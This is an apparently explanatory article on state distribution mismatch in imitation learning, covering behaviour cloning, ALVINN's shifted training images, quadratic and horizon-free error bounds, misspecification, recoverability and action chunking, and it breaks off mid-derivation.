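# State Distribution Mismatch in Imitation Learning: Training on a Demonstrator's States, Acting on One's Own

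## Policies, state distributions and learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of someone or something already doing it. For example, a program can learn to steer a car from camera images and steering angles recorded while a person drives. Engineers use imitation learning when they cannot write down the rules for a task, or even a numerical score for doing it well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the main alternative, letting a robot learn by trial and error, can be costly or unsafe. Developers of language models also use imitation when they train a model on written examples of good answers.

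A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that the learner's own choices may lead it to situations for which it has no training data, because the records cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. This gap is called state distribution mismatch, and a few definitions make it precise.

### States, policies and runs

A task of this kind proceeds in steps. The state at each step is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this might include its position, its heading and the shape of the road ahead. The car's controller outputs an action, such as a steering angle. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and often partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A rollout is one run of a policy in its environment, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the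 run.

A real robot usually has only a partial reading of the state, such as a camera image. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) makes the usual simplification of treating that reading as the state, and warns that the missing information can hurt performance.

Run a policy many times and some states turn up often, some rarely and some never. The state distribution of a policy π, written d_π, is the list of these frequencies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it by averaging over the steps of a run:

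d_π(s) = (1/T) × [P(state s at step 1) + P(state s at step 2) + … + P(state s at step T)]

Each P here is a probability when π chooses the actions. Now suppose every step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost of a run is

J(π) = T × (average cost per step, over states drawn from d_π)

The policy affects this total through both the cost of the action it picks in each state and how often it visits that state. Imitation learning goes wrong because it accounts for the costs but not the frequencies.

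### Greedy and epsilon-greedy policies

Many demonstrators are programs that rate each available action by an estimate of the reward it will lead to. A greedy policy always takes the highest-rated action. An epsilon-greedy policy takes the highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε, called the exploration rate, it picks uniformly at random among all the actions, including the highest-rated one. With k actions, the highest-rated one therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each of the others has ε/k. At ε = 0.1 with four actions, the highest-rated action has probability 92.5% and each of the others has 2.5%.

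The randomness is there for the program's own training. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, a program that learns by trial and error cannot discover that another action is better if it always repeats the same one in a given state. An epsilon-greedy policy gives every action some chance in every state. After training, the program no longer needs the randomness to learn, so it is natural to switch it off. But the exploration rate matters a good deal to anyone who then wants to copy the program, because it affects coverage, the extent to which the recorded data contain the states a learner will visit.

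### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as an ordinary prediction problem. An engineer records the demonstrator's runs, cuts them up into pairs of a state and the action taken there, shuffles the pairs, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. With M recorded pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_M, a_M), training looks for the policy π that minimises

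(1/M) × [ℓ(a₁, π(s₁)) + … + ℓ(a_M, π(s_M))]

The loss ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded action. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared difference. For a choice among a few distinct actions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's choice, so training raises that probability.

The objective is still in everyday use. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same formula for current robot models, except that a single "action" may now be a stretch of movement. The learner does not act during training in any of these versions. It makes predictions about states that the demonstrator reached, and those predictions have no effect on which states come next.

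### Where the mismatch comes in

Call the demonstrator's policy D and the learner's policy L, so that d_D and d_L are their state distributions. With enough recorded runs, the average over the data approaches an average over d_D. Behaviour cloning therefore minimises

average of ℓ(s, L) over states s drawn from d_D

where ℓ(s, L) is the learner's loss in state s, measured against what the demonstrator would do there. How well the learner copes on its own depends on

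average of ℓ(s, L) over states s drawn from d_L

Ross and colleagues give both expressions, which differ only in their subscript. If the learner matches the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator visits, the two distributions are the same and there is no problem. Any error can make the distributions differ, because a different action can lead to a different state.

The loss is 1 when the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 when it agrees. Its average over d_D is the imitation error, η, which is the learner's average error rate per step on the demonstrator's states. Most papers on the subject, including the one by Ross and colleagues, use ε for this quantity. To avoid confusion, ε below always means a demonstrator's exploration rate.

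Minimising the error on the learner's own states directly is difficult. The distribution d_L is not known in advance because it depends on how the environment responds, which is usually too complicated to calculate, so the only way to sample from it is to let the learner act. It also depends on the learner's policy, so it shifts each time training adjusts that policy. Ross and colleagues point out that this makes the optimisation problem non-convex (it can have several separate low points, so a search may get stuck in a poor one) even when the loss itself is convex. The recordings also contain no demonstrator's action for any state that the demonstrator never reached.

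Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem by assuming that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption can hold for a program that sorts photographs, because the program has no influence over which photograph comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observe that imitation breaks the assumption, since the learned policy influences the states on which it is later tested.

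The standard check on a trained model, which is to measure its error on data held out from training, can therefore miss the problem entirely. The held-out data also comes from the demonstrator's runs, so the check estimates η but gives no information about states that only the learner reaches. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, describes a learner that steered a car in a video game from screenshots. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, and its simple linear model was adequate for the task. The car still drove off the road, and using a very large training set did not fix this.

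Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, say practitioners have often noted this gap between held-out error and performance in action. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, in which policies with low held-out error again did not always succeed. That comparison is weaker evidence for the mismatch specifically, because training choices and flawed demonstrations also affected the results.

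In the video game, one wrong turn of the wheel takes the car away from the centre of the road. The view from there is unfamiliar to the policy, which makes another mistake more likely. This pattern is called compounding error.

### ALVINN, the van that had only seen the middle of the road

Dean Pomerleau met this problem with a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. His small neural network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered the Navlab, a modified Chevy van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the design. A video image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a hill of activation centred on the correct direction, and the van steered towards the hill's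 centre of mass.

The first versions of ALVINN learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. These took about six hours of computing to produce, and the network often drove poorly where real roads differed from the synthetic ones. Pomerleau then switched to training "on-the-fly", a form of behaviour cloning. A person drove the van while the network trained on the live camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the correct answer.

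Pomerleau saw two problems with training the network on a human's driving. A human driver keeps to the centre of the road, so the network would never be trained on images from a misaligned van. When driving for itself, it would sometimes stray and have to steer back, which no training example had covered. On a long straight stretch, near-identical images would also dominate the training, and the network would lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau attributed both problems to training data that did not represent the full task.

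The remedy was to create the missing views with software, which shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right. This gave 14 extra images of the road as it would look from a van up to 1.75 metres out of place. To keep the perspective right, the software moved nearby parts of the scene further than distant ones. It also changed the steering label on each shifted image to allow for the displacement, so a view from too far left was labelled with steering further to the right than the driver's.

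A companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the rule for that correction. Pomerleau used random shifts of up to 1.25 metres either way and random rotations of up to 6 degrees. The corrected label was the steering direction that would bring the displaced van to the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver had been heading for.

The system kept a buffer of 200 road scenes so that its training data stayed varied even when successive camera images were similar. Each new image added 15 scenes, the original and 14 shifted copies, which replaced 15 old ones. In the 1991 version, ten of the replaced scenes were those on which the network made the smallest errors, and five were chosen at random to help remove scenes in which the driver had steered badly. The network then made one training pass over the buffer. About 50 of these rounds were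 enough to train it, which took about five minutes with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour.

After that the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its mechanical limit. Separately trained networks drove it on a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. These results were impressive for the period, but neither paper compares the network with one trained without the shifted images, so it is unclear how much the shifting contributed to the success.

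The trick also relied on two features of road-following. Pomerleau knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could use geometry to calculate the view from a place where the van had never been. He could also use a simple steering model to calculate the right action there, without asking the driver. In many other tasks, nobody can calculate what the demonstrator would have done.

### Shifts with other causes

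In statistics, covariate shift is any change between training and use in how often inputs occur, provided the correct answer for each input stays the same. The mismatch in imitation learning is an unusual covariate shift because the learner's own actions cause it. Spencer and colleagues call it feedback-driven and distinguish two routes for the feedback. An action can change the state of the world, as when turning the wheel moves the van. An action can also enter the next input directly, if the designer has included the previous action among the policy's inputs.

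Covariate shift can also come from the world rather than the learner's actions, as it did in one of ALVINN's tests. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the training direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. The images were unfamiliar as soon as the van turned round, before the network had made any mistake. A shift is caused by the learner's actions if the familiar views would return with the human back at the wheel, and by the world if they would not.

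Covariate shift does not include changes in the correct action for a given state. Suppose a country switches from driving on the right to driving on the left. An empty two-lane road looks the same as before, but the correct steering is different, so the recorded actions are now wrong. When a learner strays from the centre of the road, by contrast, the old labels are still correct, but they are for other positions on the road.

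### A walker in a corridor

The same difficulty arises in a much smaller example. A walker moves through a long corridor of square cells, with a middle row and more rows on either side of it. The state is the walker's cell, and the four actions are a step up, down, left or right. Each run starts at the left end of the middle row and lasts T = 100 steps, too few to reach the far end.

The demonstrator's best-rated action is a step right on the middle row and a step back towards that row anywhere else. It can act correctly in every cell, but if it acts greedily it never leaves the middle row. Its data then contain only cells from that row, each labelled "right", and recording more runs only adds copies of the same pairs.

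Two learners can both have an imitation error of η = 0 even if one has learned the demonstrator's whole rule, including the step back, and the other steps right in every cell. Behaviour cloning therefore gives no reason to prefer either. If a disturbance moves them one row off course, the first returns to the middle, while the second continues along the wrong row for the rest of the run. A learner with an imitation error above zero will eventually leave the row through its own mistakes. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator would also leave the row occasionally, so its data would include some of the steps back.

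## How small imitation errors add up over a run

As the corridor shows, the damage from imitation errors depends on how often they happen and how long their effects last. Ross and Bagnell gave the standard worst-case bound in 2010. If a learner has imitation error η and no step can cost more than 1, its expected total cost over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²η. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the excess would be at most Tη.

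### Deriving the quadratic bound

Suppose a demonstrator D always chooses the same action in a given state. Let η_t be the probability that the learner L would choose a different action from D at step t of a run in which D chooses the actions. The average of η₁, …, η_T is η, so they add up to Tη.

Suppose L and D run side by side from the same starting state, and every chance event in the environment turns out the same way for both.

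1. As long as L has agreed with D at every step, the two are in the same state and have paid the same cost. L's first mistake therefore always happens in a state from D's own run, where the probabilities η_t apply.
2. The probability that L has made a mistake by step t is at most η₁ + … + η_t, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. This sum is at most Tη.
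3. Once L has made a mistake, suppose the worst: L pays 1 at every step and D pays 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most Tη.
4. Adding up the T steps gives

J(L) − J(D) ≤ T × Tη = T²η

The derivation assumes that η is an average over the demonstrator's states and that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about what happens after the first mistake, so the bound must cover a learner that never recovers. This makes the bound very general, but pessimistic for tasks where the learner can recover. *An Invitation to Imitation* therefore recommends treating T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still do harm, rather than the literal number of decisions.

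The bound is also uninformative once Tη reaches 1, because the total cost of a T-step run can never exceed T. It therefore helps only when the learner would average less than one mistake over a full run of the demonstrator's states.

### The corridor with numbers

Suppose a learner trained on the greedy walker's data steps right in every cell, except that on the middle row it steps up by mistake with probability η = 0.001. Each step that ends off the middle row costs 1. The demonstrator pays nothing. If the learner's first mistake comes at step t, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is

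η × T + η(1 − η) × (T − 1) + … + η(1 − η)^(T−1) × 1

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this sum to explain the quadratic bound informally. For T = 100, the sum is about 4.9 steps. Only 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, but those runs lose about 51 steps on average. If the walker returned to the middle row immediately after each mistake, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the expected loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much, as expected from quadratic growth.

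The bound for T = 100 is 10, about twice the actual loss, because this learner's mistakes are spread evenly over the run and a typical one comes about halfway through. A learner that goes wrong with probability 10% in the first cell, and never on the middle row after that, has the same error rate of 0.001 averaged over 100 steps. But it loses all 100 steps in a tenth of its runs, so its average loss is 10, equal to the bound.

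Ross and Bagnell's own example works out in the same way. As Ross and colleagues report it, the learner's expected total cost is

(1 − ηT) × J(D) + T²η

This is the cost for a learner that incurs the maximum cost of T with probability ηT and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator. When the demonstrator's cost is zero, the learner's extra cost is exactly T²η, so no one can tighten the bound without another assumption.

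Ross and colleagues also report an earlier example by Kääriäinen (2006), from sequence prediction. There the learner trains on predicting the next item from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction to go on. With error rate η in training, the expected number of mistakes over a sequence of length T is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2η)^(T+1)) / (4η) + 1/2

This formula follows from predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol determines the next. A slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip corrects the error. In a very long sequence, about half the predictions are wrong, however small η is. At η = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, close to the corridor's 4.9.

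### Counting whole runs instead of steps

All these examples start from a given η, but an engineer usually starts from n recorded runs, and η is the error left after training on them. The traditional argument first uses statistical theory to estimate this error as around log|Π|/n, where Π is the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. It then puts this estimate into the quadratic bound, which gives an extra cost of around T² log|Π|/n.

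Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this conclusion is often far too pessimistic. They study behaviour cloning with the negative-logarithm loss described earlier, known as the logarithmic loss. For a demonstrator without randomness they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the maximum total cost of a run. The paper uses rewards instead of costs, but the argument is the same. The horizon does not appear in the formula, so if R and log|Π| stay fixed, a task with 10,000 steps needs no more recorded runs than a task with 100.

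The result requires the policy class to contain the demonstrator's policy, an assumption called realizability. The size of the class must also not grow with T, and it typically doesn't when the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Finally, the total cost of a run must stay in a fixed range, as it does when the run is scored only as a success or failure.

The main idea is to count runs that contain a mistake, rather than steps that do. Let the run error, q, be the probability that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a run. In the simplest case, every policy in the class is deterministic, and training picks one that reproduces all the recorded actions. A policy with run error q has only a (1 − q)^n chance of agreeing with the demonstrator throughout n recorded runs. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 recorded runs, one can be 95% sure that every policy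 with a run error above 1% has disagreed with the demonstrator at least once, however long the runs are.

This run error is defined on runs in which the demonstrator acts, but it is the same on the learner's own runs, which are the ones that matter in use. Moving from one to the other would ordinarily introduce the mismatch. Here the chance of at least one disagreement doesn't change, because the two policies' runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues single this out as perhaps the most critical step in their proof. The extra cost is then at most R × q, since a run without disagreements costs the same for both policies and any other run costs at most R more.

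The logarithmic loss extends the argument to learners that give probabilities over actions. The probability of a recorded run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's part is the same for every policy, so minimising the total logarithmic loss means choosing the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are likeliest. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the demonstrator's. This distance is the sum, over all possible runs, of

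(√P(run) − √Q(run))²

where P and Q are the probabilities of the run under the two policies. It is 0 if the policies produce the same runs equally often and 2 if they have no runs in common. With n recorded runs it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and for a demonstrator without randomness the run error is at most four times the distance.

### Why both bounds are right

The derivation of the quadratic bound also uses the run error q. It shows that q is at most Tη, then counts a loss of up to T for each run with a mistake. The equality q = Tη holds only if the mistakes are spread out, with at most one per run. But after training on n recorded runs, η can be as large as log|Π|/n only if the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs that go wrong at nearly every step, which makes η about equal to q. The traditional argument combines these two worst cases, which cannot both hold for the same learner.

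So the damage can grow quadratically for a fixed η, while the amount of data needed to avoid it grows more slowly or not at all. Rajaraman and colleagues had already noticed that behaviour cloning matches the demonstrator perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example after training on a single run. The example shows how much damage a learner with error η can suffer, but not that behaviour cloning would produce such a learner.

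Under the newer guarantee, the learner stays close to the demonstrator because it rarely leaves the demonstrator's states, not because it has learned what to do elsewhere. The guarantee applies equally to the two corridor learners of the previous section, although only one of them can return to the middle row. It stops holding as soon as something absent from the recordings pushes the walker off course.

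Even with the logarithmic loss, poor training worsens performance. Foster and colleagues show that it does so by about R times the shortfall from the best achievable loss, with no factor of T. This is better than training a learner to minimise its number of wrong actions, where a small shortfall can be multiplied by T. However, they measure the shortfall in logarithmic loss over a whole run and the shortfall in wrong actions per step, so a network that falls short by the same small amount at every step will have a larger total shortfall in logarithmic loss on longer runs.

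### How much data different cases need

The table restates the bounds of Foster and colleagues as how fast the number of recorded runs must grow to keep the extra cost below a fixed level.

| Demonstrator and policy class | Total cost in a fixed range | Cost of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness, parameters shared across time steps | No growth with T | In proportion to T |
| No randomness, separate parameters for each time step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |
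| Random choices, parameters shared across time steps | No growth with T | In proportion to T² at worst |

When each step can add 1 to the total loss, some growth is inevitable because longer runs have more steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do better than growth proportional to T, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do during its own runs. DAgger lets the learner do this, and its bound is linear in T when mistakes are recoverable.

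Randomness makes a demonstrator harder to copy. Two copies of the same random policy will sometimes choose different actions in the same state, so the run error is no longer useful and the proof must use the Hellinger distance throughout. The extra cost falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many. The size of this term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its expected total cost. If no single choice can change that total by more than a constant, the T² in the last row drops to T. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator belongs in this row if the recorded labels are the actions it took.

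The T² growth for separate parameters is a real limit. Rajaraman and colleagues study small finite problems with S states, in which the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every time step. They show that behaviour cloning from n runs has an expected extra cost of at most about S × T²/n. The quadratic bound gives the right answer here because the chance of meeting a state with no label in the recordings is around S/n per step, so η is also around S/n.

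They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Again, being able to question the demonstrator during n runs does not help. In a state that never came up in those runs, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where any of the actions lead. The proof uses a problem in which a wrong guess in such a state hurts performance for the rest of the run. If the learner is told in advance how the environment responds to each action, their method can reduce the T² to T^1.5 for a demonstrator without randomness. It copies the demonstrator in the recorded states and uses the known dynamics to choose actions in the others.

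Most practical systems use one network for all time steps, so they fall in the more favourable rows of the table. But a policy with shared parameters can still become more complicated as the task gets longer, and then log|Π| is not fixed.

### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the run length in several simulated tasks. In each case the learner had the same network architecture as the demonstrator but started from random weights, so the policy class contained the demonstrator. They rescaled the rewards to keep the total in a fixed range at every run length.

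In Walker2d, a two-legged figure has to walk to the right by controlling its joints. The demonstrator was a small network trained by trial and error, with its randomness switched off during recording. As the runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between learner and demonstrator hardly changed. In the Atari game BeamRider, the gap shrank a little with longer runs. The paper suggests that this is because a longer run contains more pairs of states and actions to learn from.

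The results were less clear-cut for text. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had to complete strings containing three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. A second transformer then learned from the first one's output, and the gap did grow with length. The paper's explanation is that longer strings require a more complex policy. A rough measure of that complexity, the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, also grew. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both the gap and the complexity measure grew more mildly. This fits the theory, but the theory's no-growth result did not hold for the only task that involved generating text.

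They also checked how well held-out loss predicts performance. During one Walker2d training run, the held-out logarithmic loss tracked the learner's reward closely. With squared error, some policies with roughly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards. The earlier warning about held-out error is therefore less serious for some losses than for others, at least when the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly.

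### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

A network that copies a person is not guaranteed to be able to reproduce that person's behaviour. *An Invitation to Imitation* calls realizability, the assumption that it can, "generally far too strict". A small language model may be unable to reproduce a larger one, and a robot may have to copy someone who can see things that its camera cannot. This is called misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes it from errors due to too little data or incomplete training, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. It can be severe even in simple problems. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes a demonstrator that favours the two extreme actions on a scale, while every policy in a common linear class must favour one end.

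Behaviour cloning may not find the best policy in the class, even when that policy is quite good. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They treat text generation as imitation, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. With the logarithmic loss, the trained policy's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator can be larger than the best policy's by a factor that grows in proportion to T, even with unlimited data.

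For example, suppose a deterministic demonstrator writes 100-token texts, and the class contains only two policies.

- Policy A is perfect on 99% of prompts. On the remaining 1% it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1.
- Policy B gives every correct token a probability of 0.98, whatever the prompt.

The average logarithmic loss per text is 0.01 × 100 × ln(10) = 2.30 for A and 100 × ln(1/0.98) = 2.02 for B. Training therefore selects B, even though B makes at least one mistake in 87% of texts and A does so in about 1%. A's loss is higher because A makes many mistakes on a few prompts, but a text with a hundred mistakes may be no worse than a text with one.

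Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better method could avoid the problem. The recordings contain enough information to do so, since the ρ-estimator, a statistical technique that compares policies on whole runs, keeps the factor constant. But it requires searching over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large classes. Methods that add up a separate loss for each step cannot in general avoid a factor proportional to T, though the proof uses a class without shared parameters and an extremely small misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor for a simple family of language models.

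Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, dispute the interpretation of this result. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole runs, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's probability for a run and the learner's. The KL divergence of a run is exactly the sum of the divergences at its steps, so the logarithmic loss minimises the same quantity they use for evaluation. By this measure, the trained policy is within a constant factor of the best one at any horizon. Only the error due to limited data grows with T, and more recordings can reduce it. They conclude that the factor of T is an artefact of the Hellinger distance.

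Their mathematics is compatible with that of Rohatgi and colleagues, but the disagreement still matters, as the example above shows. The KL divergences of A and B are the losses already calculated, 2.30 and 2.02, so B is the better policy by that measure, but it is the worse choice for anyone who needs texts without mistakes. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to turn a KL divergence into a limit on extra cost, which is at most R × √(KL/2). For policy B this limit is slightly more than R, so it is uninformative. A measure of how often whole runs go wrong seems more useful for predicting failures. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adopts one, defining misspecification as the probability that a policy deviates from the demonstrator at any point in a run.

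Some experimental evidence suggests that misspecification matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained demonstrators that could read the full state of a simulator, then had learners copy them from only the three most recent observations. The tasks were a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, with horizons between 50 and 450 steps. The learner's shortfall under behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon, even after they rescaled rewards to a fixed total and divided the shortfall by the average error in predicting actions. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks with learners that could represent their demonstrators, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data.

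The two studies used different tasks and observations, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. Misspecification is also unlikely to be the only cause. In continuous control, a learner usually matches the demonstrator's actions only approximately, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues informally that some dependence on the horizon may then be unavoidable. Song and colleagues found that the shortfall grew less with the horizon when they trained the same kind of learner with DAgger, and they think this is likely because the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes.

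## Whether a mistake can be undone

The quadratic bound allows for a learner that never recovers from its first mistake. A car that drives off a bridge can't recover, but many mistakes are easy to correct, such as drifting half a metre from the centre of the lane. Recoverability, written μ, is the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

### The price of one wrong action

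Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the run when the policy takes action a in state s at step t and the demonstrator D chooses all later actions. Then

μ = the maximum, over all steps t, states s and actions a, of Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, D(s))

A low μ means that the demonstrator can repair any mistake cheaply.

In the corridor, each step that ends off the middle row adds a penalty of 1. A walker that steps off the middle row is penalized only once, because the demonstrator would bring it back on the next step. The worst mistake is to step further away when already off the row. This leaves the walker two rows further out than a step back would have, which adds two penalized steps, so μ = 2. Now suppose there is a cliff on either side of the middle row, and a walker that falls receives a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. A wrong action at the first step then adds a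 penalty at every step of the run, so μ = T = 100.

Recoverability also limits the total cost. Let the learner L choose the first t actions of a run and the demonstrator the rest. Raising t from 0 to T turns the demonstrator's run into the learner's. Each increase changes the expected cost by the price of one learner action, in a state that the learner reached. That price is at most μ, and it is zero if the two policies agree there. Therefore

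J(L) − J(D) ≤ μ × T × η_L

where η_L is the learner's average error rate per step on its own states. Ross and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2011.

The rate η_L can be much higher than η. For the corridor learner that never returns after a slip, η is 0.1% but η_L is 4.9%, because its actions differ from the demonstrator's at every step once it is off the row. The corridor's low μ does not help this learner, because μ describes how well the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. A learner benefits from a low μ only if it has also learned to recover.

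### When no action is exactly right

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner almost never outputs exactly the demonstrator's angle. If every difference counts as a mistake, the error rate is 1 and the bounds above are useless. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues have the same problem because they require the learner to be close to the demonstrator in Hellinger distance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is not feasible for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

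The effect of a small difference in action can die out or grow. Control theorists call the favourable case incremental input-to-state stability. A system is stable in this sense if, when we run it twice from slightly different starting states and with slightly different actions, the effect of the different start fades with time, and so does the effect of each difference in the actions.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version in which these effects fade at a geometric rate. If the two runs have states x_t and x′_t and actions u_t and u′_t, then

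‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ C ρ^(t−1) ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C × [ρ^(t−2) ‖u₁ − u′₁‖ + … + ρ ‖u_(t−2) − u′_(t−2)‖ + ‖u_(t−1) − u′_(t−1)‖]

The double bars denote distance, C is a constant of at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. For example, if C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, two runs that start in the same state and whose actions always differ by at most 0.01 stay within 0.1 of each other, however long they last. Zhang and colleagues regard this property as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

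A system is open-loop stable if the inequality holds when the actions come from a fixed list. It is closed-loop stable under a given policy if the inequality holds when that policy reacts to the state at every step. In the closed-loop case, u and u′ stand for small disturbances to the policy's actions. A broom balanced on a palm is not open-loop stable, but a skilled hand makes it closed-loop stable. A robot arm is usually open-loop stable if its commands are positions and fast motor controllers hold the arm to those positions.

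### A learner that destabilises a stable system

Suppose the state is a single number x and the next state is 0.5x + u. With u = 0, x halves at every step, so the system is open-loop stable. The demonstrator chooses u = 0.3x, which makes the next state 0.8x, so the system is also closed-loop stable. The learner has learned too strong a response, u = 0.6x. If every recorded run starts within 0.001 of zero, the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's by at most 0.0003 on the demonstrator's states.

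In the learner's own run, however, the next state is 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x. Starting from 0.001, x reaches 13.8 after 100 steps and about 190,000 after 200. Real cost functions usually have a ceiling, so in practice these figures mean that the accuracy needed rises exponentially with the horizon. To keep x below 1, this learner would have to start within 0.00007 of zero for 100 steps and within 0.000000005 for 200.

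This example shows the growth but is too simple to prove it unavoidable. A learner that considered only straight-line rules could calculate the 0.3 from a single recorded pair. The lower bounds come from systems in which the recordings do not determine the answer.

### What the demonstrator's data cannot settle

Simchowitz and colleagues first consider problems that seem favourable. The system is stable with and without the demonstrator, and both are smooth and deterministic. The learner's policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state. They prove that, for some of these problems, the learner's error in its own runs is larger than the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with T. The result depends on the form of the policy and not on how it is trained, so it covers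 behaviour cloning and every other method that learns a policy of this form from the recordings alone.

The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system is real. Always outputting zero would be safe, since both systems are stable when left alone, but it would match the recorded actions poorly. Any policy that matches them well destabilises one of the systems. The argument depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions.

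Simchowitz and colleagues also built such a system and trained several learners on it. An ordinary network trained with squared error went badly off course. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and executing four or eight predicted actions at a time improved it further. But taking random actions, or none at all, eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system's stability kept the resulting errors from accumulating.

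The other lower bound concerns systems that may be unstable if left alone, like the broom. In the worst case, the error of any method that learns only from the demonstrator's runs grows exponentially, whatever form its policy takes. A good balancer keeps the broom almost upright, so the recordings contain little information about how to recover from a tilt. Avoiding this growth requires different data or further interaction. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works even in an unstable system if the demonstrator stabilises it and the recorded runs are spread out enough.

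These are worst cases, and continuous tasks do not always behave this way, as Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment showed. Error growth also depends on the type of action. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that errors can grow like 2^T if a gap in the state carries over in full to the next step and the policy's reaction adds a second gap of the same size. If each action sets the robot's next position, they find growth of order T² instead.

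### Acting without looking

Action chunking means predicting several future actions from one observation and executing some or all of them before the next observation. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since 2023 has used it. Control engineers usually advise against acting for long without feedback, so the success of action chunking needs explaining.

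The one-number system gives a first explanation. In a recorded run, the demonstrator's actions shrink by 20% at each step: 0.3x, 0.24x, 0.192x and so on, where x is the starting state. Suppose the learner predicts a sequence of the right shape but twice the size, 0.6x, 0.48x, 0.384x and so on. Executing ℓ of these actions before looking again multiplies the state by

2 × 0.8^ℓ − 0.5^ℓ

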